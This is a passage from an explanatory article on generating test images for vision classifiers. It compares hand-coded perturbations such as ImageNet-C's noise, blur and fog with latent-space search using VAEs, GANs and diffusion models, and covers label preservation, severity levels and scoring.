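# Learned generators and hand-coded perturbations as test inputs for vision models

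## Testing a vision model beyond its labelled test set

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. Its developers normally evaluate it on a held-out test set, a collection of labelled images that they keep out of training. A *test input generator* is a procedure that produces new images, each with an expected label, for further testing. Some generators apply a *hand-coded perturbation*, an image change that a person has written as a fixed rule, such as increasing the brightness, adding blur or rotating the image slightly. Others use a *learned generator*, a second neural network trained on images to create or edit them. With either method, producing a new image is easier than determining its correct label.

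### What held-out accuracy measures

Test-set accuracy is an estimate of a model's accuracy in use. The two should match, up to sampling error, if the test images come from the same distribution as the images the model is later used on (roughly, the same sources in the same proportions). With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is about one percentage point.

Deployment often breaks the condition. A hospital buys a new scanner, or a camera that took its training pictures in summer meets snow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats this as a gap between a training distribution P and a deployment distribution Q:

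$$\text{error}_Q = \text{error}_P + (\text{error}_Q - \text{error}_P)$$

More test images from P improve the estimate of the first term but leave the bracket unknown, because a model can make no errors on images from P and still fail on images that P never produces.

Accuracy can fall sharply on new images even when they are collected to match the original test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used the same photo-sharing site and a similar period of uploads, and gave paid annotators the original instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model in the study dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error could not explain the drop, and overfitting to the old test set was unlikely because the models' ranking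 hardly changed. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images, and they could recover the old scores almost exactly by choosing only the easiest candidates. Accuracy on the original test set therefore predicted the models' ranking on the new images well, but not their scores.

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, work with chest X-rays and mammograms, where models with similar validation scores can fail in quite different ways on a new scanner or patient group. Testers could check for this directly by collecting labelled images from the new setting, but a fair test needs a large cohort with a matching mix of cases. For a rare disease or a single clinic, such a cohort may not exist, so testers make the images instead.

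### The test oracle problem

Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a test oracle as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour in the system under test. The *test oracle problem* is the difficulty of knowing the correct output for a newly generated input. The problem is somewhat easier in ordinary software, where a crash is an obvious fault and a square-root function can raise an exception on a negative number (Riccio and Tonella, 2022, *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*). A neural network accepts any array of pixels of the right size without raising such an error, so an animal classifier given a photograph of a car returns the name of an animal.

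People can label the new images by hand, but every image adds work. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* that a program can't simply do the labelling instead, because if testers had a procedure that gave the right label for any image, nobody would need to train a classifier.

The usual way round this is to start from a *seed image*, one with a known label, and to change it only in ways that should keep the label. Write $O(x)$ for the correct label of an image $x$ and $f(x)$ for the label that the model returns. Dunn and colleagues describe the change as a perturbation function $t(x, p)$, where $p$ holds the parameters of the change, and add a constraint $d(p)$ that is true only for changes that leave the label alone. The new image then takes over the seed's label, and the model fails the test when

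$$d(p) \text{ is true and } f(t(x, p)) \neq O(x).$$

For brightness, $p$ is a single number and the constraint is a range of permitted values. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of fog that takes two numbers, density and frequency. The strength setting of such a change is called its *severity*. In the most common pixel-level method, $p$ is an array as large as the image, $t(x, p) = x + p$, and the constraint is $\|p\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, so no pixel value may change by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. The same scheme covers learned generators. Dunn and colleagues use a generator to produce a seed of a requested class, then add small numbers to the outputs of the generator's internal layers to shift features like the object's texture or position. The constraint is a cap on the total size of those numbers.

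These tests rely on $d$ to guarantee that the label survives, but in practice a person picks $\epsilon$ without knowing whether it will. When Dunn and colleagues showed people images from their learned generator, about 80% had kept the seed's label. They considered that high enough to reveal faults, which seems right, but it makes a count of those faults unreliable. A tighter constraint would lose fewer labels but also find less, since a test that changes each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ can expose only sensitivity to changes of that size.

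Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) avoid labels altogether in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*. They use two stand-in oracles: either the model's prediction on the new image differs from its prediction on the seed, or two models disagree about the same image. Both are easy to check, but neither reliably identifies errors. A changed prediction is correct if the edit has turned one digit into another, and two models that make the same mistake will agree. Duan and colleagues treat a changed prediction as a sign of excessive sensitivity, not a definite mistake, so their failure counts may include correct predictions.

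### Validity, label preservation and realism

An image is *valid* if people can confidently assign it to some class in the task, and *label-preserving* if it still belongs to the class of its seed. Its *realism* is how closely it resembles a real photograph of the condition it should show or, for a task like handwriting, a real example. A *true failure*, which Riccio and Tonella call a true misclassification, is a misclassified test image that is both valid and label-preserving, whether or not it is realistic.

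Suppose the seed is a handwritten 9, and the model returns some other digit for each of these images:

| Image made from the 9 | Valid | Label-preserving | Realistic | True failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crude, blocky drawing of a 9 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A convincing handwritten 4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| A grey smear | no | no | no | no |

A plain count of misclassifications gives equal credit to every misclassified image, including those that no longer match their expected label. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) includes a set of images that all have the expected label 9, but only one still looks like a 9 to humans. An image can also be realistic but invalid, such as a photograph of a car used to test an animal classifier.

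An image generated from a 5 can look like a convincing 4, so a reviewer who checks only for realism would not notice that the original label no longer fits. Riccio and Tonella found this problem with photographs of house numbers. One tool, which searches a learned generator for misclassified images, started from 5s and produced realistic house numbers that people often read as other digits.

Realism is a difficult criterion because it depends on a reference. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, treats an image as realistic if it is a plausible sample from some stated distribution. A scan from MNIST, the standard set of small handwritten digits, is realistic as a handwritten digit but not as a natural photograph. A tester also can't identify realistic images just by computing how probable they are. Theis gives the example of a program that simulates a coin with a very slight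 bias towards heads. The most probable long sequence is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a bug.

Published studies do not use "validity" and "label preservation" consistently. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors saw each image with its source class and answered whether it was a valid example of that class, which combines the two properties in one question. Of the MNIST images made without the method's regularisation, 11 out of 25 passed, but this figure does not show whether the other 14 were illegible or were good examples of another digit. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that adds effects such as snow or a cartoon style to generated images, asked annotators to judge whether the object fitted the class, ignoring realism, and gave them a middle option, "partly class". Pass rates from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

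### Three kinds of learned generator

Learned generators build images from a *latent space*, a compressed set of coordinates learned in training. Each point in the space is a list of numbers called a latent vector. A small change to this vector can alter the style or pose of the whole object, while a small change in pixel space would only add speckle. A search through latent space therefore repeatedly adjusts the vector, generates an image from it and runs the tested model on that image.

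In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder network maps an image to a region of latent space, and a decoder network rebuilds an image from a point sampled in that region. Training penalises the difference between the original and rebuilt images. A second penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, pulls the encoder's output towards a simple bell-shaped distribution. Together, the random sampling and the second penalty make the latent space smooth, so that neighbouring points decode to similar images. VAEs appeal to testers mainly because the encoder lets them start from a real seed image with a known label and explore the latent space around it.

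A generative adversarial network (GAN) also trains two networks, but they compete. The generator turns random vectors into images, while the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. According to Maryam and colleagues, the results often look more real than a VAE's, but training is less stable and can end in mode collapse, where the generator produces only a narrow range of images. A conditional GAN takes a class label as a second input. The usual design has no encoder, so testers typically start from a random vector and a requested class, and the seed's label is only as reliable as the generator's ability to produce images of that class.

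Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. During training, a fixed procedure adds a little random noise to an image at each of many steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. Latent diffusion models run these steps in the compressed space of an encoder and decoder, which saves computation. The widely used Stable Diffusion also takes a text prompt, so testers can get the expected label from the prompt and search for test inputs by altering the starting vector. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) name heavy computation and weak control over the output as the main obstacles to large-scale testing with these models.

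### Worst-case and ordinary perturbations

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change that an attacker, or an algorithm playing the attacker, designs to make one particular model fail. Ordinary corruptions such as blur or sensor noise arise without any reference to the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced the ImageNet-C benchmark of corrupted photographs, complained that researchers had come to use "adversarial robustness" and "robustness" interchangeably. In the notation above, robustness to ordinary corruptions is an average over settings $p$ that the tester draws without looking at the model:

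$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\Pr_x\big(f(t(x,p)) = O(x)\big)\right]$$

Adversarial robustness is the share of images for which no permitted change at all causes an error:

$$\Pr_x\big(f(x+p) = O(x) \text{ for every } p \text{ with } \|p\| \le \epsilon\big)$$

A model can do well on images with random noise and terribly on images altered by an attacker. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) calculate how this happens for a linear model, whose errors all lie on the far side of a flat boundary. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values typically moves it a distance of $0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.54$. If the model errs on just 1% of such noisy copies, the nearest error is only about 0.23 from the original, more than twenty times closer than a typical copy. Random noise almost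 never points in the direction of that error, which an attacker searches for deliberately. The neural networks that Ford and colleagues measured came close to the same relation.

The two properties are therefore related, and Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training also raised tolerance to noise on average. But this doesn't mean that one can substitute for the other. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) describes earlier work in which adversarial training made models worse under other shifts in the data, and identifies conditions in which it makes them better.

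Comparisons with learned generators often use an adversarial tool as the pixel-level method. Riccio and Tonella consider such tools more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, since few of their images resemble anything a working camera would record. Producing more realistic images than an adversarial tool is therefore little evidence of how a generator compares with hand-coded fog or blur. *Guided search* uses the tested model's outputs to steer towards errors, and testers can apply it to a brightness setting as readily as to a generator's latent vector.

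### What the evidence has to answer

A failure count can be trusted only if the test images are valid and still match their labels. A true failure on an image that looks unrealistic still counts, but developers have less reason to expect it in service.

How well test images reveal faults depends partly on what the model has already seen. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on web-scale data, which contains plenty of blur and compression damage. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect exposure to similar images during training. These models are not immune to such corruptions, though. Liu and colleagues tested large general-purpose vision models from OpenAI and Meta and found that a glass-like blur still cut the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier by 9.4%.

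Test images can rank models correctly without predicting their failures in use. When the ImageNet test set was rebuilt, for example, models' accuracy fell sharply but their order held. Only real images from the new condition can check either the ranking or the predicted failures. Stammel and colleagues made that check on chest X-rays, using real images from another manufacturer's scanner. For models moved to Philips scanners, standard changes to brightness, contrast and sharpness consistently understated the real loss of performance, while images from a learned generator came closer to it. However, they ran each hand-coded change at a single severity, and they acknowledge that the right severity probably varies with the perturbation, the dataset and the model.

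## How hand-coded perturbations work

Most hand-coded perturbations are a few lines of arithmetic on pixel values. Whoever writes one must choose which real effect to imitate and how strong to make it. The ImageNet-C benchmark provides a standard list of effects at set strengths, and researchers still use it. For example, *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate a training method meant to make networks more robust.

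### The ImageNet-C corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs. Each type has five severities, so there are 75 altered versions of every photograph.

| Family | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | poor light, the random arrival of light particles, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | a badly focused lens, a patterned pane, a moving camera |
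| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | precipitation, ice on the lens, haze, changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG compression | lighting conditions, local stretching, enlarged low-resolution files, lossy storage |

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" asks researchers not to train on its test corruptions and supplies four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for use during development.

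The exact settings are in the code. YAMLE, an open-source machine-learning toolkit, includes an adapted copy. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to each value:

$$x'_i = \text{clip}(x_i + \sigma z_i), \qquad z_i \sim N(0,1)$$

Here "clip" cuts off anything below 0 or above 1, and $\sigma$ is 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 or 0.38 for severities 1 to 5. The brightness corruption first converts each pixel to hue, saturation and value, where the value $V$ is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers. It then raises only the value:

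$$V' = \text{clip}(V + b), \qquad b = 0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0.3,\ 0.4,\ 0.5$$

At severity 1, a grey pixel (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A brown pixel (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.5, 0.25, 0.125), because keeping hue and saturation fixed means multiplying all three numbers by 1.25.

The weather effects are crude imitations of real weather. The program makes fog by generating a random cloud texture for each image and adding it to the whole picture. It makes frost by blending in part of a stored photograph of ice, and snow by laying blurred random specks over a whitened version of the original.

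### Scoring a model

Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the percentage of images that model $f$ misclassifies under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of a fixed baseline, the early image network AlexNet. The result is the corruption error:

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

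Suppose a model's error rates under noise are 40, 50, 65, 80 and 90%, and AlexNet's are 55, 65, 80, 92 and 98% (these numbers are invented). The sums are 325 and 390, so the model's corruption error is 325/390, or 83%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this score over the 15 corruptions. Lower scores are better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

A second version of the score, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error on clean images. If those errors are 24% for the model and 44% for AlexNet, the sums fall to 205 and 170, and the score is 121%. The model makes fewer errors than AlexNet under noise, but noise increases its error rate more.

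The same thing happened with real networks. ResNet-50 is much more accurate than AlexNet and had an mCE of 76.7, but its relative mCE was 105. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two, and that the better scores mostly reflected better accuracy on clean images. The scores for individual corruptions fit this reading. ResNet-50's clean error was 55% of AlexNet's, and its corruption error for brightness was 57, so brightness hardly affected its lead. Its corruption error for Gaussian noise was higher, at 80, but part of that increase may be a ceiling effect, since two networks that both fail on nearly every image will have a ratio close to 100.

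The mCE also gives every corruption equal weight, which is convenient for a public benchmark but doesn't reflect how often each corruption occurs in a particular deployment. Images from a warehouse camera, for example, will often have motion blur but never frost.

### Tools that search for failures

ImageNet-C uses the same corruptions for every model. DeepXplore and DLFuzz instead adjust simple changes to an image until the tested model gives a different answer, which makes them early examples of guided search.

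Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, start with several models that do the same job and a seed image that all of them put in the same class $c$. The tool picks one model $F_j$ at random and tries to separate it from the others by maximising

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to class $c$. The first two terms keep the other models confident while lowering the confidence of $F_j$. The last term is the output of a neuron $n$ that no test has yet activated. It is there to raise *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that at least one test image pushes above a threshold, by analogy with the share of a program's code that its tests run. At each step the tool calculates the gradient, which gives the effect of every pixel on this total, and moves the image slightly in the direction that increases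 it.

Left alone, this procedure would produce adversarial noise. Pei and colleagues therefore restrict each step to one of three effects:

- *Light* adds the same amount to every pixel or subtracts it from every pixel, depending on the sign of the average gradient.
- *Occlusion* changes only the pixels inside one small rectangle, to imitate something blocking part of the lens.
- *Blackout* darkens many tiny squares, to imitate dirt.

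When restricted to lighting changes, DeepXplore can only make the whole picture lighter or darker until the models disagree, although a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values that could be changed separately. It still found serious errors. One steering network correctly turned left on a photograph of a road, but turned right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. Across all its tasks, DeepXplore found about one disagreement between models per second on a laptop.

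*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) removes the practical obstacle of needing several similar models. It compares a single model's predictions on the seed and on the altered image. It adds faint noise across the image to lower the score of the original class, raise the scores of the classes ranked just below it and activate chosen neurons. It continues from an altered image only if that image has raised coverage and is still very close to the seed.

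DLFuzz produced 47 failing images from 20 seed images for a small digit classifier, while DeepXplore produced 20 from the same seeds and made much larger changes to them. However, DLFuzz can keep several images from a single seed, so the larger count doesn't necessarily mean it found more separate faults. Guo and colleagues looked through all 366 of their failing images and found none in which the perturbation had changed what the image showed.

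Riccio and Tonella class both DLFuzz and DeepXplore as mainly adversarial. The label fits DLFuzz better than it fits DeepXplore's light setting, since a camera with a different exposure could easily record a darker road. The value of neuron coverage is also doubtful. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that higher coverage is not reliably associated with finding more errors and often leads to less natural images.

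### Geometry, depth and combined changes

Geometric changes move pixels instead of recolouring them. A rotation by angle $\theta$, for example, takes the point $(u, v)$, measured from the centre of the image, to

$$(u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta,\ u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta).$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich included rotation, shifting, scaling and tilting in ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames in which the object gradually turns or slides, for example. The score is the share of adjacent frame pairs for which the model's prediction changes. In the scaling sequences, the prediction of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed for 15.6% of pairs, although adjacent frames look almost the same. The score measures consistency and needs no labels, so a model that makes the same wrong prediction throughout a sequence gets a perfect score.

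A small rotation rarely changes an object's class, but a half turn makes a 6 into a 9. More detailed labels are easier to invalidate. An object detector has to draw a box around each object, and if the tester warps the image without warping the reference boxes to match, the test penalizes correct predictions. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that their own results for elastic transforms contain this error.

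Flat images also lack depth. Real fog hides a distant lorry before it hides the car in front, but ImageNet-C's random clouds take no account of distance. In the standard optical model of fog, a point at distance $d$ with colour $x$ appears as

$$x' = x\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

where $A$ is the colour of the fog and $\beta$ its density. With $\beta = 0.02$ per metre, an object 10 metres away keeps 82% of its own colour and an object 100 metres away keeps 14%. 3D Common Corruptions, which Kar, Yeo and colleagues published in 2022, uses depth in this way to make coded effects follow the geometry of the scene. The same information helps with focus, since a lens blurs objects according to their distance. Depth does not automatically make a test harder. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 73.2 on the 3D version and 76.7 on ImageNet-C, though the two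 benchmarks contain different corruptions.

Real conditions also occur together, as when a car drives through fog at dusk with a dirty lens. The number of tests grows quickly when changes are combined. Arif and colleagues give the example of three changes with six levels each, counting "no change" as a level, which makes $6^3 = 216$ tests, or 916 if the order of the changes matters. If the changes acted independently, testers could skip most of these tests. A model with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three separate changes would have an accuracy of $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \approx 0.50$ under all three.

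Changes often interact, so Arif and colleagues run all the single and paired tests and train a second model on the results to predict the rest. Over 90% of its predictions were within 0.1 of the true accuracy. That figure is somewhat inflated because it includes the tests used for training. Even in the harshest region, where all three changes were strong and every test was new, the error in average accuracy was at most about 0.11.

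Combining changes makes it harder to know whether an image is still recognisable. Arif and colleagues show two altered versions of one driving scene, each with severity levels that add up to 10. They judged the version with four changes likely to be valid and the version with three likely to be invalid. An automatic image-quality score separated these two, but on small photographs of objects, the more recognisable image sometimes scored worse.

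### Why pixel distance is a poor measure of change

Many adversarial tests cap the L2 distance between the seed and the altered image, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If a tester adds 0.1 to every value of a 224 by 224 colour image, and no value reaches the upper limit, the distance is

$$\sqrt{224 \times 224 \times 3 \times 0.1^2} \approx 38.8.$$

Adversarial tests on images of this size commonly limit the distance to 3. The brighter image is nearly thirteen times that far from the original, yet it looks like the same photograph with a slightly longer exposure. To stay within the limit, the tester could brighten each pixel by only 0.008, or about two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

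Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ also gives a distance of about 38.8, although it covers the picture in visible grain. A small distance does not guarantee that the label stays correct. Erasing eight white pixels from the top of a handwritten 9 gives a distance of only $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$, but it could open the loop and leave a 4. The distance measures the total change in pixel values, while recognition depends on where the changes fall and whether they form a pattern.

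Moving an object slightly or changing its background produces a large L2 distance between the original and altered images, so a limit on that distance excludes most of the changes a learned generator can make, as well as ordinary changes in daylight.

### What a severity level means

A severity of 3 means different things for different kinds of image change, which Becker and colleagues trace to separate research traditions. In corruption benchmarks, the number refers to a row in a table of settings that the designers chose to stress models. Image-quality researchers ask people how bad a picture looks, so they space the levels by visible difference. In studies of real cameras, strength depends on physical causes. Motion blur, for example, depends on how fast the camera moves and how long the shutter stays open. Some camera faults are abrupt and hardly have levels.

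Becker and colleagues classify each change by its cause (the environment, the sensor and lens, image processing, or transmission) and by its visible effect. They then measure how strong each level really is. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\left(\frac{1}{\text{mean squared change}}\right).$$

It is in decibels, and a lower figure means a larger change. Adding 0.1 to every value gives exactly 20. These are some of their average results for ImageNet-C's corruptions on photographs from COCO, a standard collection for object detection:

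| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Brightness | 21.7 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Saturation | 22.9 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.5 | 12.7 |
| Elastic transform | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

The strongest JPEG compression changes pixels less than the weakest noise does. Some scales also don't run in order, because their levels change the image in different ways. In YAMLE's copy of the code, saturation levels 1 and 2 reduce the colour in a picture, while levels 3 to 5 increase it. The first two levels of the elastic transform shift large parts of the image, and the later ones mainly add fine ripples.

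Like any pixel distance, PSNR can misrepresent how different two images look. By this measure, brightness is a larger change than Gaussian noise at every level. Becker and colleagues therefore also use LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal responses to the two images. On LPIPS, level 5 JPEG compression and level 4 frost are about equal (0.42 and 0.40), although frost changes pixel values about five times as much. They present all these figures as descriptions of the change, not predictions of how hard the image will be for a model.

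Severity levels also differ between versions of one benchmark. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the code's strongest Gaussian noise has $\sigma = 0.10$, which falls between levels 1 and 2 for full-sized photographs. When Becker and colleagues tested an object detector, ImageNet-C's corruptions generally reduced its performance more than changes from image-quality research at the same nominal level. A report that a model "fails at severity 3" is therefore of little use unless it also gives the underlying setting.

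### What fixed rules do well

The best argument for hand-coded perturbations is that a failure is easy to interpret. If a classifier recognises a dog in the original photograph but not after the tester adds 0.2 to the brightness, the brightness caused the failure, because nothing else in the picture changed. The tester can then try 0.1 and 0.15 to find where the failure begins, and repeat the test after retraining. With a learned generator, darkening the scene may also alter the dog.

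The original label usually remains correct for the same reason. Changes in brightness, mild noise and compression leave the object's outline in place, and the program cannot turn a dog into a cat. The label becomes less reliable at high severities, which Hendrycks and Dietterich describe as ranging up to "pulverizing".

The methods also require little work and computation. With PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a small Python package, a tester can apply any of 19 corruptions by giving its name and a severity. The tester doesn't have to train a generator or collect images of the new condition. In experiments by Arif and colleagues, altering small photographs of objects took 9% as long as running the classifier on them. For handwritten digits, it took 77 times as long, but only because that classifier was tiny.

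Other people can exactly repeat a test that uses hand-coded perturbations. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute their corrupted photographs as files and advise researchers to use them, so that every model is tested on the same images. Regenerating the images is less reliable, because noise and fog are random and programmers rewrite the functions. YAMLE, for example, implements motion blur differently under the same name. The stored files have a small flaw, because they are lightly compressed JPEGs and so even the "Gaussian noise" images contain a little compression damage.

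### What fixed rules leave out

Hand-coded perturbations are simple, so the tests are easy to interpret, but for the same reason they ignore the content of the scene. ImageNet-C adds snow to images of kitchens as well as mountains, and the snow never settles on the ground. Its brightness perturbation lightens a street without moving the shadows or switching off the headlights. A model that handles these perturbations has shown that it tolerates white specks or paler pixels, which is only part of handling real winter conditions or midday light.

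Most of these rules also keep the test close to its seed. Riccio and Tonella point out that small pixel changes may leave large areas of valid input untested. For example, changing the blur or contrast cannot turn a photograph of a cat's face into one of the same cat from behind, so the tests will include that view only if the seeds do.

The larger limit is that someone has to think of each effect and code it. Arif and colleagues accept this limit in their own tool, which they recommend for exploring a known family of changes, not for discovering new ones. A model that passes one test may still fail closely related ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types. Becker and colleagues found that real camera and system faults caused kinds of failure that the usual benchmark corruptions represent poorly.

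Because the list of corruptions is fixed and public, developers can also design their methods to do well on it, even if they never train on it directly. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) observed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that new ways of altering training images had greatly improved ImageNet-C scores, but that researchers still poorly understood how these alterations were related to the test corruptions. Yang and colleagues' results show why that relation matters. When they applied their method to a network already trained on mixtures of altered images, its mCE improved from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but got slightly worse, from 74.8 to 75.4, on ImageNet-C̄, a benchmark with a different list of coded corruptions.

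## How learned generators make test images

A hand-coded rule changes every picture in the same way, but a learned generator can turn a dog's head or replace the car in front with a lorry, because its training captures how groups of pixels vary together. Testers can control a generator by changing its starting vector or its internal values, or by giving it a written instruction. With any of these methods, they need a way to find changes that make the tested model fail, and a reason to believe that the original label still applies.

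### Searching the latent space

Maryam and colleagues wrote one search procedure and ran it with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, so that differences in the results could not come from the search method. The procedure is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a group of latent vectors, drops the worst and makes new ones by combining and randomly changing the rest. The search needs the tested classifier's confidence scores but no access to its internal workings.

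Each candidate image $x$ gets a score, its fitness:

$$\text{fitness}(x) = \sigma_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \neq \text{expected}} \sigma_i(x)$$

Here $\sigma_i(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in class $i$. The search tries to make this number small. A positive value means that the classifier still gives the expected label, and a negative value means that it has made a mistake. The algorithm runs as follows:

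1. Generate the seed image and drop the seed if the classifier already gets it wrong.
2. Make 25 mutated copies of the seed vector $z$ with the rule $z' = z + \delta\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ holds a random number from a standard bell curve for each coordinate and $\delta$ is the step size.
3. Generate an image from each vector and calculate its fitness. If the lowest fitness is negative, return that image and stop.
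4. Otherwise keep the ten vectors with the lowest fitness. Double $\delta$ if the best fitness has not improved since the previous round, and reset it to its starting value if it has.
5. Make 15 new vectors. For each one, pick two of the ten survivors at random, join the first part of one to the last part of the other, and mutate the result. Then clip every coordinate to the range observed for that generator.
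6. Return to step 3, and give up after 250 rounds.

In an invented example with two latent coordinates and $\delta = 0.1$, the seed vector $(0.50, -1.20)$ produces a 9. The classifier gives 0.90 to "9" and 0.07 to "4", so the fitness is 0.83. In the first round, one mutation draws $\varepsilon = (1.3, -0.4)$ and gives $(0.63, -1.24)$. The classifier gives the new image 0.62 for "9" and 0.31 for "4", so its fitness is also 0.31. This is the best fitness in the group and improves on the seed's 0.83, so $\delta$ stays at 0.1.

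In the second round, the algorithm combines the first coordinate of this vector with the second coordinate of another survivor, $(0.42, -1.05)$, to get $(0.63, -1.05)$. A mutation with $\varepsilon = (0.8, 1.5)$ moves it to $(0.71, -0.90)$. The classifier now gives 0.41 to "9" and 0.52 to "4". The fitness is $-0.11$, so the search stops and returns the image. If the best fitness had stayed at 0.31, the next mutations would have used $\delta = 0.2$.

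The fitness function does not check that the image still shows a 9, and a perfect handwritten 4 would score better than an awkward 9. The label depends on the seed and, for the GAN and the diffusion model, on the requested class. The diffusion model's guidance scale determines how closely the image follows the text prompt. Maryam and colleagues used 3.5 to make seeds and 1.4 during the search. They say this choice helps preserve the label during mutation, although they also say that a lower value ties the image less closely to the prompt.

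The clipping in step 5 is meant to prevent invalid images, and preliminary experiments showed that it was essential. But the constraint is loose because it treats each coordinate separately. A vector of 100 numbers drawn from a standard bell curve typically has a length of about 10. A vector with every coordinate at 4 would pass a limit of ±4, but its length would be 40, far from any vector the generator received in training.

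A tester with access to the classifier's internals can use gradients instead of random mutation. In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues did this for a classifier of German traffic signs. Their generator is a conditional VAE, whose decoder takes a class label and a latent vector of 16 numbers. The search starts from a random latent vector with coordinates between $-1$ and 1. It then takes 20 steps of 0.05 in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, keeping each coordinate within 0.5 of its starting value.

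The classifier misclassified 75.9% of the images produced by the search, against 7.8% of images from random vectors. The random images were easier than real test photographs, on which the classifier's error rate was 10.9%, presumably because vectors near the centre of the latent space produce typical signs. When Speth and colleagues widened the random range to ±2, the error rate rose to 32.8% without any search. These rates assume that the decoder produced the intended sign. They also depend heavily on the search and the sampling range, so comparing a searched latent vector with a fixed brightness setting would wrongly attribute the effect of the search to the generator.

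### Changing a generator's inner layers

The starting vector is not the only place to intervene. Dunn and colleagues argue that changing it alone greatly reduces the kinds of feature a tester can alter, so they also change the outputs of the layers inside a GAN. A generator with $n$ layers $g_1, \dots, g_n$ normally passes the output of each layer to the next. Dunn and colleagues add an array of numbers $p_i$ to each output on the way:

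$$a_0 = z, \qquad a_i = g_i(a_{i-1}) + p_i, \qquad \text{image} = a_n$$

If one layer outputs $(0.2, 1.5, -0.7)$ and $p_i$ is $(0, 0.3, 0)$, the next layer receives $(0.2, 1.8, -0.7)$ and processes it as usual. With every $p_i$ at zero, the result is the unaltered seed image. The similarity constraint limits the combined size of all the additions:

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \|p_i\|_2^2} < \epsilon$$

The search usually aims for a particular mistake, such as a palace that the classifier labels as a castle. Let $f_y$ be the classifier's confidence in class $y$, $t$ the target class and $c$ a safety margin. The search tries to lower

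$$L(p) = \max_{y \neq t} f_y - f_t + c$$

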